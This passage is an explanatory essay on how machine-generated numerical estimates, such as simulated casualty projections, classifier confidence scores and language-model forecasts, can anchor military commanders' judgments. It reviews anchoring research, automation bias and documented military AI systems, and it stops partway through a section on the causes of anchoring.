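# Anchoring of Commanders' Judgments on Machine-Generated Numerical Estimates

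## What anchoring is and why commanders' numbers are exposed to it

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to stay close to a number they have already encountered. Psychologists have studied it for about fifty years, mostly with general-knowledge questions. The conditions that produce it are also common in military planning, where staffs give commanders projected figures that are increasingly generated by software.

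Suppose that before studying the ground or the enemy, a brigade commander reads in the plan for a river crossing that a simulation projects 120 casualties. From the maps and reports alone, the commander would have estimated 300. The simulation's output merits some weight, and considering it carefully would have lowered the estimate to 240, but the commander settles on 170.

The 120 is the anchor, a number that a person sees before making a judgment and that may shift the judgment toward it. The adjustment is the difference between the anchor and the commander's final estimate, here 50. The anchoring effect is the part of the shift toward the anchor that the anchor's information does not justify, here the 70 casualties between 240 and 170. In a real headquarters, nobody can observe the 300 or the 240 because the commander has already seen the 120, so researchers give different anchors to different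 people and compare their answers.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100, then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 percent among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent among people whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65, according to LitCharts' guide to Kahneman's later book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, though the 1974 paper does not mention this. A 1973 version of the paper was a technical report for two US defence agencies, the Office of Naval Research and the Advanced Research Projects Agency.

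The anchoring effect has replicated well. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* cites a replication project in which anchoring on factual questions was stronger across 36 samples than in the original study, while several other psychological effects failed to replicate. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average difference at 0.825 standard deviations and finds that it stays large after correction for publication bias. It also finds smaller effects, or none, when the anchor is a random number or measures a different dimension from the answer. The wheel is therefore an unfavourable case for anchoring, because its numbers are random. A casualty projection is not random and uses the same scale as the commander's estimate, so neither limit applies to it.

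The strength of anchoring also depends on when people see the anchor. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants made eight estimates and read the anchor either before or after the background information. When they read the anchor first, their estimates were on average 51 percent as far from it as the true value was, compared with 68 percent when they read it last. If this result holds for officers, a brief that puts the projected figure on its first page would anchor them more than one that puts it after the background information.

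### How a machine's estimate differs from a wheel

A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement toward it is an error. A machine estimate is a figure that a formula, simulation, statistical model or language model produces and a person then sees. It usually carries some information, so moving toward it can be right. Tversky and Kahneman regarded adjustment from a starting value as a usually effective way to estimate, though one that leads to predictable mistakes. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives the example of a buyer valuing a four-bedroom house, who does well to start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door.

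How far the commander should move toward the simulation's estimate depends on how accurate the two estimates are and how much information they share. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists working with AI, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note that going halfway is generally rational when advice is well intentioned and independent of a person's own first estimate. In the river-crossing example, 240 is a third of the way from the commander's unaided estimate of 300 to the simulation's 120. That would be sound if the commander had reason to give the unaided estimate twice the weight of the simulation's. If both estimates rely on one intelligence report of enemy strength, an error in the report moves both numbers together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

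Collins uses an experiment by other researchers to show how easily a sensible response can be mistaken for a bias. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from a model's predictions. The researchers told them the model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. On the test cases the model was about 66 percent accurate, and the researchers lowered this to 58 percent by reversing eight of its predictions. They called it anchoring bias when workers followed the wrong predictions. Collins objects that the workers had been given good reason to trust the model and acted on it. In a second experiment of the same design, people with the model's help did worse than unaided people when the model was wrong and better when it was right.

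Collins goes further and argues that people usually anchor too little, since statistical models beat them at most prediction tasks of this sort and they make the output worse by changing it. This is fair for tasks with many past cases and a known error rate, but it applies poorly to a casualty projection for an operation nobody has carried out before. The commander may have no record of the model's errors there, and may know things about the enemy that nobody entered into the model.

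### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Anchoring overlaps with two other errors people make when using decision aids, software that gives a commander or staff estimates or recommendations but leaves the decision to a human. Automation bias is following a machine's output when it is wrong and the person could have known better. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when following it would have improved the judgment.

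The psychologist Linda Skitka divides automation bias into errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence. For *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights with or without a monitoring aid. Those with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges could not. When the aid failed to announce six events, they missed 2.44 of them on average, while students without the aid missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though they thought its instructions were only about 82 percent accurate, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, about 89 compared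 with 84 for those without it.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the opposite error, giving a machine's estimates too little weight. In most of its five studies, people forecast how well business students had done, then chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. The model consistently forecast better than the humans. People who had watched it make forecasts, and so had seen it err, chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat the human.

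Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same military task. West Point cadets and members of the public identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues counted switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and refusing a correct one as algorithm aversion. They cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of the harm that aversion can do. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

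Automation bias and algorithm aversion are errors in whether a person accepts a machine's output. Anchoring is an error in how far a person moves away from a number, which could also come from a predecessor's estimate or a newspaper. Suppose the simulation in the river-crossing example left out a minefield that the commander knows about. Copying the 120 into the order anyway would be automation bias. Arriving at 170 would be anchoring, because the commander rejected the machine's figure but still ended up too close to it. If the simulation were in fact sound, throwing out its figure because last month's projection missed would be algorithm aversion. Open distrust of a number is therefore weak evidence that it had no influence, since the wheel influenced people who had no reason to trust it.

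Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring separately. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In about 7 percent of cases, experts abandoned a correct first assessment after seeing wrong AI advice, which the researchers counted as automation bias. Across all the images, the AI's estimate received nearly half the weight in the final answer, almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and the researchers called this anchoring. That weight is close to what they describe as rational for independent advice, so the study shows that the AI's estimate influenced the experts but not how much of that influence was error.

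### Four kinds of figure, and what exposes them

The figures at issue are casualties, force requirements, probabilities of success, and timelines such as the number of days to an objective. All are forecasts on a familiar scale, and a commander can adopt any of them without redoing the work behind it.

*Heuristics and Biases in Military Decision Making*, a 2010 article by US Army Major Williams, applies anchoring to force levels and chances of success. The number of American troops in Iraq averaged 138,000 from May 2003 to April 2007, and Williams argues that it was not raised earlier because decision makers were attached to the first figure. The case is suggestive at best, since a shortage of available units or political reluctance could also explain the delay.

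A plan that needs several things to go right is less likely to succeed than any one of them, but people tend to start from the chance of a single stage and adjust too little. Williams lists six objectives for the 2003 invasion and, for illustration, gives each an independent 75 percent chance. The chance of achieving all six is then 0.75 to the sixth power, or about 18 percent. Real objectives are seldom independent. If success at one makes the next easier, the chance of achieving all six is higher, though it can never exceed 75 percent. Tversky and Kahneman observed that the same error makes people too optimistic about finishing projects on time, and an advance that must clear one obstacle before it reaches the next has the same structure as such a project.

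Commanders seldom learn whether such figures were right. An army fights a given battle once, and nobody finds out how many casualties the rejected plan would have caused. Only a long run of similar forecasts could test a forecast of 70 percent success, so one failed attack does not refute it. Williams gives an example of a wrong estimate that events never tested. During the Second World War, the British had about 4,000 troops on Cyprus and used a sham headquarters, false radio traffic and a planted defence plan to persuade the Germans that there were 20,000. German analysts suspected the figure was too high, but Germany held to it for the remaining three years of the war.

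These quantities are also highly uncertain, which makes estimates of them more susceptible to anchoring. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, in which anchoring grew with the size of the quantity people were judging, from dots in an array to hotel prices. The proposed explanation is that a wider range of values seems plausible for larger quantities, and this uncertainty amplifies an existing bias rather than creating it. By that logic, a projection of several thousand casualties should influence judgment more than a projection of a dozen, although the experiments did not test casualty estimates.

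Military writers mention time pressure most, but the evidence that it strengthens anchoring is mixed. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report of 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, and Kahn and colleagues describe targeting software that reportedly brings information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The pathologists relied more on the AI's figure when they had to hurry. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found stronger anchoring under cognitive load and weaker anchoring among people who felt they knew more about the subject. But *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, found no effect of time on anchoring in four studies with 898 participants. Cognitive load may matter more than time pressure, and people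 in a combat headquarters usually face both.

Finally, the outcomes that matter most to a commander, such as the destruction of a battalion or the collapse of a front in a day, are rare. Williams notes that people judge such risks by the disasters they can remember and expect nothing worse. An officer who remembers no comparable case has little basis for disputing the first figure they see.

Anyone who writes or reads such a brief still has to ask how far a first machine number limits the adjustment that follows and what weakens that limit. Researchers have hardly ever studied these questions directly in commanders who have an AI's casualty or success estimate. Kahn and colleagues call the evidence on how militaries interact with AI limited, and the cadets in their own study identified aircraft rather than estimating quantities. Most of what is known comes from analysts, forecasters, physicians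 and students, whose feedback, stakes and time to think differ from a commander's.

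## How machines produce casualty, success and timeline estimates

How much weight a machine estimate deserves depends partly on how the machine produced it. The estimate of 120 casualties in the river-crossing plan could come from a short multiplication, the average of a thousand simulated battles or a paragraph written by a language model, and it would look the same on a briefing slide. Commanders also see confidence scores from image-recognition software, which resemble a chance of success but rate how closely an image matches a label.

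### Loss-rate formulas

The simplest way to estimate casualties is to multiply the number of troops by the share lost per day and the number of days of fighting. The planner takes the daily rate from records of earlier battles that seem comparable. A force of 20,000 losing 0.5 percent a day over 10 days would have 20,000 × 0.005 × 10, or 1,000, casualties. In military usage, that total includes the wounded and missing as well as the dead.

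This version applies the rate to the starting strength every day, which assumes that replacements make up each day's losses overnight. Without replacements the force shrinks, and the total is slightly lower, at 20,000 × (1 − 0.995^10), or about 978. The choice of rate has a much larger effect, since 1 percent a day instead of 0.5 doubles the first answer to 2,000. Planners can estimate timelines with similar arithmetic. Covering 60 kilometres takes five days at 12 kilometres a day and ten days at 6.

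When a casualty estimate is wrong, the usual reason is that its rate came from a battle unlike the one ahead. The multiplication can't show whether 0.5 or 1 percent is the better rate, and the result looks equally exact with either. The total also doesn't show where the losses fall. A thousand casualties are 5 percent of the force, but if 900 of them come from 4,000 infantry in the leading battalions, those battalions lose more than a fifth of their people and may be unable to keep fighting. The problem of choosing a comparable battle is much older than AI. Staffs made casualty projections for the planned invasion of Japan in 1945 and for the wars with Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

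Statistical models replace the planner's single rate with patterns fitted to many conflicts. One of them, VIEWS, publishes forecasts of conflict deaths up to 36 months ahead, with a single number for each month and each cell of a map grid covering Africa and the Middle East. It forecasts deaths in a place, not the losses of a particular brigade following a particular plan. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a rival model with VIEWS over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. The researchers chose six months because they thought a full year was probably too long to predict reliably.

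### Repeated combat simulation

A combat simulation starts from the two forces, their weapons, the terrain and the plan, and calculates the battle in small time steps. The simplest models use equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. In these models, each side's losses in a step are proportional to the number of enemies still firing. Later programs draw random numbers to determine whether a shell hits or a bridge stands, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently.

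Analysts run the program hundreds or thousands of times. The mean number of casualties across runs becomes the casualty estimate, the mean duration becomes the timeline, and the share of runs in which the force takes its objective becomes the chance of success.

Suppose the 120 in the river-crossing plan came from 1,000 such runs. In 900 of them, the bridge holds and the brigade suffers 80 casualties. In the other 100, artillery destroys the bridge while the lead battalion is on the far bank, and the brigade suffers 480. The mean is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 480 = 120, although no run ended with 120 casualties. A commander who sees only the mean does not learn that the most likely result is 80, or that one run in ten ends with 480. A plan that produced exactly 120 casualties in every run would have the same mean but require different medical preparations and perhaps a different decision.

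Even the full spread of results is usually too narrow, because every run shares the same assumptions. In this example, increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 100,000 would cut the standard error of the mean from about four casualties to less than one, but this only makes the estimate of the program's own average more precise. If the enemy has twice the artillery that the staff entered, all 100,000 runs are wrong in the same direction.

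The chance of success has the same weakness. The brigade takes the far bank in 900 of 1,000 runs, so the brief gives 90 percent, but that figure applies only to the enemy the staff described. Suppose the staff think there is a one-in-three chance that the enemy has the extra artillery, which would lower the chance of success to 60 percent. The overall chance is then two thirds of 90 plus one third of 60, or 80 percent.

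### Classifier confidence scores

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example by labelling a vehicle in a satellite image as a truck or a missile launcher. It computes a raw score for each category, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the raw scores are 3.0 for launcher and 0.5 for truck, the confidence in "launcher" is e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^0.5), or 0.92.

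That step does not compare the 0.92 with a record of past results. The score is a sound probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 92 of every 100 objects with this score turn out to be launchers. A classifier that is well calibrated in testing can be badly calibrated in the field, because the mix of objects changes. Suppose it detects 90 percent of launchers and mistakes 5 percent of trucks for them. In a test with 500 of each, it raises 475 alarms, and 95 percent of them are correct. In a district with 10 launchers and 990 trucks, the same classifier raises about 59 alarms, and only 9 of them, about 15 percent, are correct.

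Weather and camouflage also affect how accurately software identifies targets. According to Pentagon data first published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. These figures are at least two years old, and the software has probably improved since.

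Even a perfectly calibrated 0.92 is the probability that the object is a launcher, not that the mission will succeed. Suppose the launcher has an 80 percent chance of still being there when the weapon arrives, the weapon then has a 90 percent chance of destroying it, and its destruction has a 70 percent chance of opening the road the brigade needs. The chance that all of this goes right is 0.92 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 46 percent, which is about half what an officer would expect if they read 0.92 as the mission's chance of success.

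Cut-offs discard information that the score holds. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, tells a fictional story based on technology that Airwars describes as already in military use. In the story, software rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and it classifies everyone at seven or above as a member. One man scores exactly seven. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. Command then receives an intelligence report that presents the man as an enemy fighter, although his score was borderline.

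### Probabilities stated by language models

A language model takes in a question with some background, often including recent news, and writes an answer that contains a probability. It generates the percentage in the same way as the words around it, and does not have to simulate battles or consult a table of loss rates.

Instructions and extra software can make the process more orderly. The forecasting platform Metaculus tells its bots to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and what could lead to a yes or a no, before giving a final percentage. Cassi AI's system, one of the strongest in 2026, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final figure.

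The usual failure is a percentage that does not match how often such events happen, or that conflicts with the model's other answers. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked five models separate questions about the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. On the eve of the war, all five treated American strikes as imminent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash also gave fairly high odds that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy first, because news reports mentioned progress in the talks. A staff officer who asked only about strikes would have given a rather different briefing from one who asked only about sanctions or diplomacy.

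### How accurate language models are at forecasting conflict

Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence. If the event doesn't happen, the first scores about 0.30 and the second about 0.90.

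One successful forecast proves little about the accuracy of a system's probabilities. Bedő (2026), in *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?*, a Hungarian article drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that on 19 February 2026 an AI system called Vico estimated an 89 percent chance of American action against Iran by the end of March. The attack came on 28 February, but that outcome would also have been consistent with a forecast of 60 percent.

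The study by Li and colleagues comes closest to a wartime test because the war began after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcome. The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave each model only news published before that moment, and asked 42 questions whose answers could be checked at least a week later. On average, the stated probability was 0.28 away from the outcome, reported as a score of 0.72. This score is not the share of questions the models got right, and answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.50.

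Exaggerated forecasts can also score better on this measure. If an event has a true chance of 70 percent, a forecast of 70 percent lies 0.42 from the outcome on average, while a forecast of 100 percent lies only 0.30 from it. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecast of 70 percent scores 0.21 and the forecast of 100 percent scores 0.30. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the result, and they treat the scores as secondary to their reading of the models' reasoning. The differences between topics are more useful. The models averaged 0.79 on economic effects such as gas prices, 0.74 on the outbreak of fighting, and 0.67 on both the widening of the war and political signals. Their lowest score, 0.55, came when nine countries were already involved and Israel had sent ground troops into Lebanon. A commander's questions tend to resemble the harder ones,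 because they depend on what an enemy will choose to do.

The models also estimated when the war would end, and their estimates grew longer. In the first phase, up to 28 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted a framework for a ceasefire in two to eight weeks. By 6 March it predicted a formal framework in six to twelve weeks. A headquarters that asked for an estimate on the first day would have started from two to eight weeks. The researchers did not grade these timelines because the war was still going on when they published.

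Results are much worse on a task closer to casualty estimation. Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, asked language models whether deaths in a conflict over the next 14 days would exceed 130 percent of the recent two-week level. The 310 cases came from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and deaths rose that much in 65 of them. The language models received conflict statistics, economic indicators and the output of two conventional statistical models.

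With a single forecast per case, Llama 3.3 reached an F1 score of 0.278. F1 combines the share of real escalations predicted with the share of escalation predictions that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The published figures work out to 25 escalations correctly predicted and 90 false alarms. Predicting escalation in every case would have scored 0.35. The best variant required the model to name the type of uncertainty and take a matching corrective step, such as comparing conflicting sources. It reached 0.379, with 44 escalations correctly predicted and 123 false alarms. After statistical correction, the probabilities had a Brier score of about 0.166, the same as always forecasting the overall escalation rate of 21 percent.

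Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, both used in the study, date from 2024, and newer systems forecast far better on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people selected for their exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench, the institute's test, includes questions built from economic and financial series and from ACLED, a database of armed conflict events.

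Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. The paper objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and update them often. It also raises the problem of copying. Many ForecastBench questions come with a prediction-market price, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Language models can anchor on numbers too, though on this test copying a well-informed price is a good way to score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entrants on the test and found none that reliably beat the price it received. There is no prediction market for a brigade's river crossing, so a staff that asks for a casualty estimate gets one the model produced without a market price.

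Tournaments against live human opponents don't rely on an old baseline, and they show nearly the same progress. Metaculus pits a team of the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. That spring they were ahead on 21 questions that asked for a quantity, but that is too few to support a firm conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, a gap that could easily be due to chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

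The best AI systems now forecast ordinary public events about as well as the best people. But commanders mostly ask for conditional forecasts, such as how many casualties there will be if the brigade crosses here rather than ten kilometres upstream. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the open problems because nobody yet knows how far the models' success extends to them. They are also harder to check, since the rejected crossing never takes place.

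### What militaries have fielded

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort video footage by computer, and now combines battlefield data and intelligence reports in one program (GZERO Media, *How AI is being used in the Iran war*). Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping to strike ten times as many targets on the first day of the war with Iran as would have been possible before.

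Most of Maven's known outputs to commanders in the Iran war were recommendations. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. Georgia Tech describes Claude, Anthropic's language model, as a part of Maven that helps planners sort information and set priorities. A commander who wrongly accepts a target from a list shows automation bias rather than anchoring, because the recommendation contains no quantity to adjust from. Other uses of AI involve neither a recommendation nor an estimate. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command told senators that AI tools cut the time needed to pass threat intelligence to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

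Fewer numerical outputs are documented. Maven's object labels rest on classifier scores like those described above. Israel's Lavender system, which identified suspected combatants as targets in Gaza, also used confidence levels. Kahn and colleagues conclude that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. By their account, the accepted level was largely a policy that commanders set in advance, whereas a casualty projection would be a forecast they receive.

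The figure closest to a casualty projection is the estimate of how many civilians are present at a target. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists collateral damage estimates among the tasks for which militaries use AI, and notes that the degree of automation varies by task. Few details of the calculations are public, but a simple example shows how one could go wrong. Suppose a building has 40 registered residents, and phone activity in the neighbourhood has fallen to a quarter of its normal level. A program that reduces the number of residents in the same proportion would estimate that 10 people are present. If the families who stayed in the neighbourhood have gathered in that building because it has a cellar, the true number could be 60.

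Bad records also make estimates wrong. An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to Klare. RUSI attributes the strike to what appears to have been faulty historical data. If an outdated file doesn't show that a building is a school, a program that relies on it will estimate too few civilians inside, even if the rest of the calculation is careful.

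There is little public evidence that a commander in a real operation has received an AI's estimate of friendly casualties, chance of success or days to an objective. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how, and how much, American forces use Maven and other AI tools in Iran. Secrecy could explain the lack of evidence as easily as restraint, since a planner whose targeting software includes a language model could request such an estimate just by typing a question.

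## Why a first number pulls later estimates

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* lists five explanations, and there are others. More than one may be right, but none accounts for every result. They also lead to different expectations about the effect of a trustworthy figure.

To compare them, suppose the river-crossing simulation's past projections usually came within 20% of actual losses. Its projection of 120 casualties again leaves out the minefield the commander knows about. That accuracy is a reason to stay near 120, but the mines are a reason to go higher. Suppose weighing both properly would lead to an estimate of 200. If the commander's estimate is lower, the difference is the anchoring effect.

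### Adjustment that stops too early

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich later added that people check each new value as they adjust and stop at the first one that seems plausible. Plausible values form a range, so people who start outside it stop near the end closest to the anchor.

This explanation fits best when people supply the starting number themselves. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) gives the example of Americans estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, who often recall 212°F and adjust downwards for the thinner air. There is also some direct evidence that people adjust in steps. Röseler and colleagues describe a price-negotiation experiment in which participants recorded each adjustment and moved in one direction by smaller and smaller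 amounts.

A 1995 experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman is harder to explain this way. One group estimated quantities such as the height of Everest without an anchor. The researchers used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as low and high anchors for a second group, who first said only whether the true value was higher or lower. In the first group, 15 percent had answered below the low anchor, but a much larger share of the second group said the true value was below it. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, point out that the second group had not yet given an estimate and so had nothing to adjust. Anchoring can therefore occur without adjustment, even if adjustment sometimes contributes.

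If adjustment takes time, hurrying people should also strengthen anchoring. Röseler and colleagues found no such effect in four studies, but only two are informative. In one, a time limit cut the median time spent on a list of river lengths from 266 to 124 seconds. In the other, a limit cut the average time to answer a general-knowledge question from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds. Anchoring was large in both and about equally strong with and without the limit. The other two used unusual response formats and found no overall pull toward the anchor, so they provide little evidence about how time pressure affects anchoring. Hurried participants may also have taken the same steps faster.

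Under this explanation, the commander starts at the program's projection of 120 and moves up to the first figure that seems plausible. If the mines make anything from 160 to 240 plausible, the commander stops at 160, which is 40 below the midpoint of that range. The program's good record does not prevent this. If the program had projected 300 instead, the same commander would have come down only to 240.

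### Recalling evidence that fits the number

Strack and Mussweiler proposed that an anchor affects which facts people recall. To decide whether a quantity is above or below the anchor, people consider whether it might equal the anchor and look for facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind more easily when they make their own estimate. *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) reports four studies in support. In a related experiment, participants said whether Germany's average temperature was above or below an anchor of either 5°C or 20°C. Those given the low anchor then recognised words such as "snow" faster, while those given the high anchor recognised words such as "sun" faster.

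Chapman and Johnson similarly argue that an anchor makes people think of features that fit it. Someone who values a bus trip after seeing a low price may picture hard seats and diesel fumes, while a high price suggests a touring coach with reclining seats. In their experiments, anchoring weakened when they prompted participants to think of how the item differed from the anchor. Prompts to think of similarities had no effect, presumably because people were already doing so. The pattern also held when the anchor was openly random. Anchoring was stronger when participants listed an item's features beforehand, which suggests that an anchor has more influence when people have more information in mind to select from. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) found no anchoring when the comparison with the anchor brought to mind only information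 that people would have thought of anyway when making their estimate.

Other tests have not supported the theory. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, an entry in a database of replications, records one failed attempt, by Harris and colleagues in 2019, to repeat a key result. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, participants compared an item with an anchor and then named an example from the item's category, but the anchors did not bring matching examples to mind. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified. That may go too far, since these failures do not explain Chapman and Johnson's results with prompts.

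If selective recall does occur, the projection of 120 would remind the commander of the enemy's weak artillery and last spring's easy crossing, and the minefield would come to mind less readily. The program's record would not change this, because even random numbers have the effect. But a good record could make the commander overconfident, because the remembered facts would look like independent support for a trusted projection, even though the projection had prompted the commander to remember them.

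### Numbers that nobody compared with the answer

In most anchoring experiments, researchers ask people to compare the anchor with the answer, or the anchor could plausibly be informative. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) used five studies with University of Virginia students to test whether a number can influence an estimate when researchers don't ask for that comparison and the number has no plausible bearing on the answer.

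In the first, 116 students took part in a mock quiz show. Those in the anchor groups drew a slip of paper that always read 1,930. Some compared this number with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of physicians in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of UN countries, which was 159. Among students who knew little about the subject, seeing 1,930 raised estimates in both groups, even the one that had compared it with the number of physicians. It had no effect on students who rated themselves as knowledgeable.

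The second study varied how much attention 549 students paid to the anchor. Each questionnaire in the anchor groups carried an identification number between 1928 and 1935, and the students later estimated how many physicians were in the phone book. Wilson and colleagues measured the effect as a correlation, where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large. The correlation was 0.16 when students only noted the colour of the ink, 0.29 when they checked whether the number was above 1920 or 1940, and 0.48 when they compared it with the number of physicians. Checking that the number had four digits produced no reliable effect. Wilson and colleagues concluded that a number must receive enough attention to act as an anchor, though the ink colour result suggests that a little attention can be enough.

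In the anchor groups, 79 percent of students said the number had not affected their answer, but these students still estimated 322 physicians on average, compared with 221 among students who saw no number.

In the third study, 110 students copied numbers around 4,500, supposedly for handwriting analysis, and then estimated how many students at their university would develop cancer within 40 years. Copying five pages of numbers raised the estimates, but copying one page did not. The estimates did not differ reliably between students who copied the numbers and students who worked them out by counting up or down.

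The last two studies tested ways to prevent anchoring. Offering 58 students a restaurant dinner for the most accurate answer did not weaken it. In the final study, 408 students estimated the number of physicians, and most of them were warned about anchoring. Students who saw no anchor estimated 219 on average. Those who learned in advance that a large number would push their estimates up still averaged between 487 and 539. Another group averaged 745 before hearing the warning, then lowered their answers, but not by enough.

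These results are hard to explain by selective recall, because an identification number gives people no reason to search their memory for facts about physicians. Strack and Mussweiler had found that considering a figure for the Brandenburg Gate's width did not influence estimates of its height, and Chapman and Johnson acknowledge that the two findings partly conflict. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a number still active in memory comes to mind as a possible answer. Lieder reports that later work found the effect is smaller without a comparison and depends on how people encounter the number.

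If this is the cause, the simulation's accuracy matters only because people give more attention to a figure they trust. Commanders give a casualty projection plenty of attention anyway, and they cannot recall the right answer as the knowledgeable students could.

### A changed sense of what is large

Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use a scale without changing what they believe about what they are judging. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, give the example that 1,000 pounds may sound like a reasonable weight for a giraffe, but it sounds enormous to someone who has just been thinking about 15 pounds. Frederick and Mochon found that seeing a number changed later answers on the same scale but not related judgments on similar scales. If the number had changed people's beliefs, it should have changed both.

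*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports that anchors still influenced estimates after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, while the number people had considered immediately before the estimate had little effect. This conflicts with the scale-distortion explanation, which predicts that the most recent number should matter most because it sets the current sense of what is large.

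A commander under this influence could understand how dangerous the mines are and still write down 150, because 200 looks high beside the program's 120. This could happen regardless of the program's record. A staff could test for the problem with a question that doesn't involve numbers, such as which past battle the crossing will resemble. If the commander names a battle that had 200 casualties, the error lies in how the commander uses the scale. Medical planners who received only the written 150 would still prepare for too few wounded.

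### Taking the number as a hint

People usually mention a number for a reason. A staff officer who asks whether losses will exceed 120 implies that 120 is realistic, and Lieder notes that treating such a question as a clue is rational in everyday life. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, estate agents who toured a house valued it higher when its listing price was higher. Chapman and Johnson count this as anchoring on a number that should be irrelevant. Wilson and colleagues disagree because sellers often base a listing price on an appraisal.

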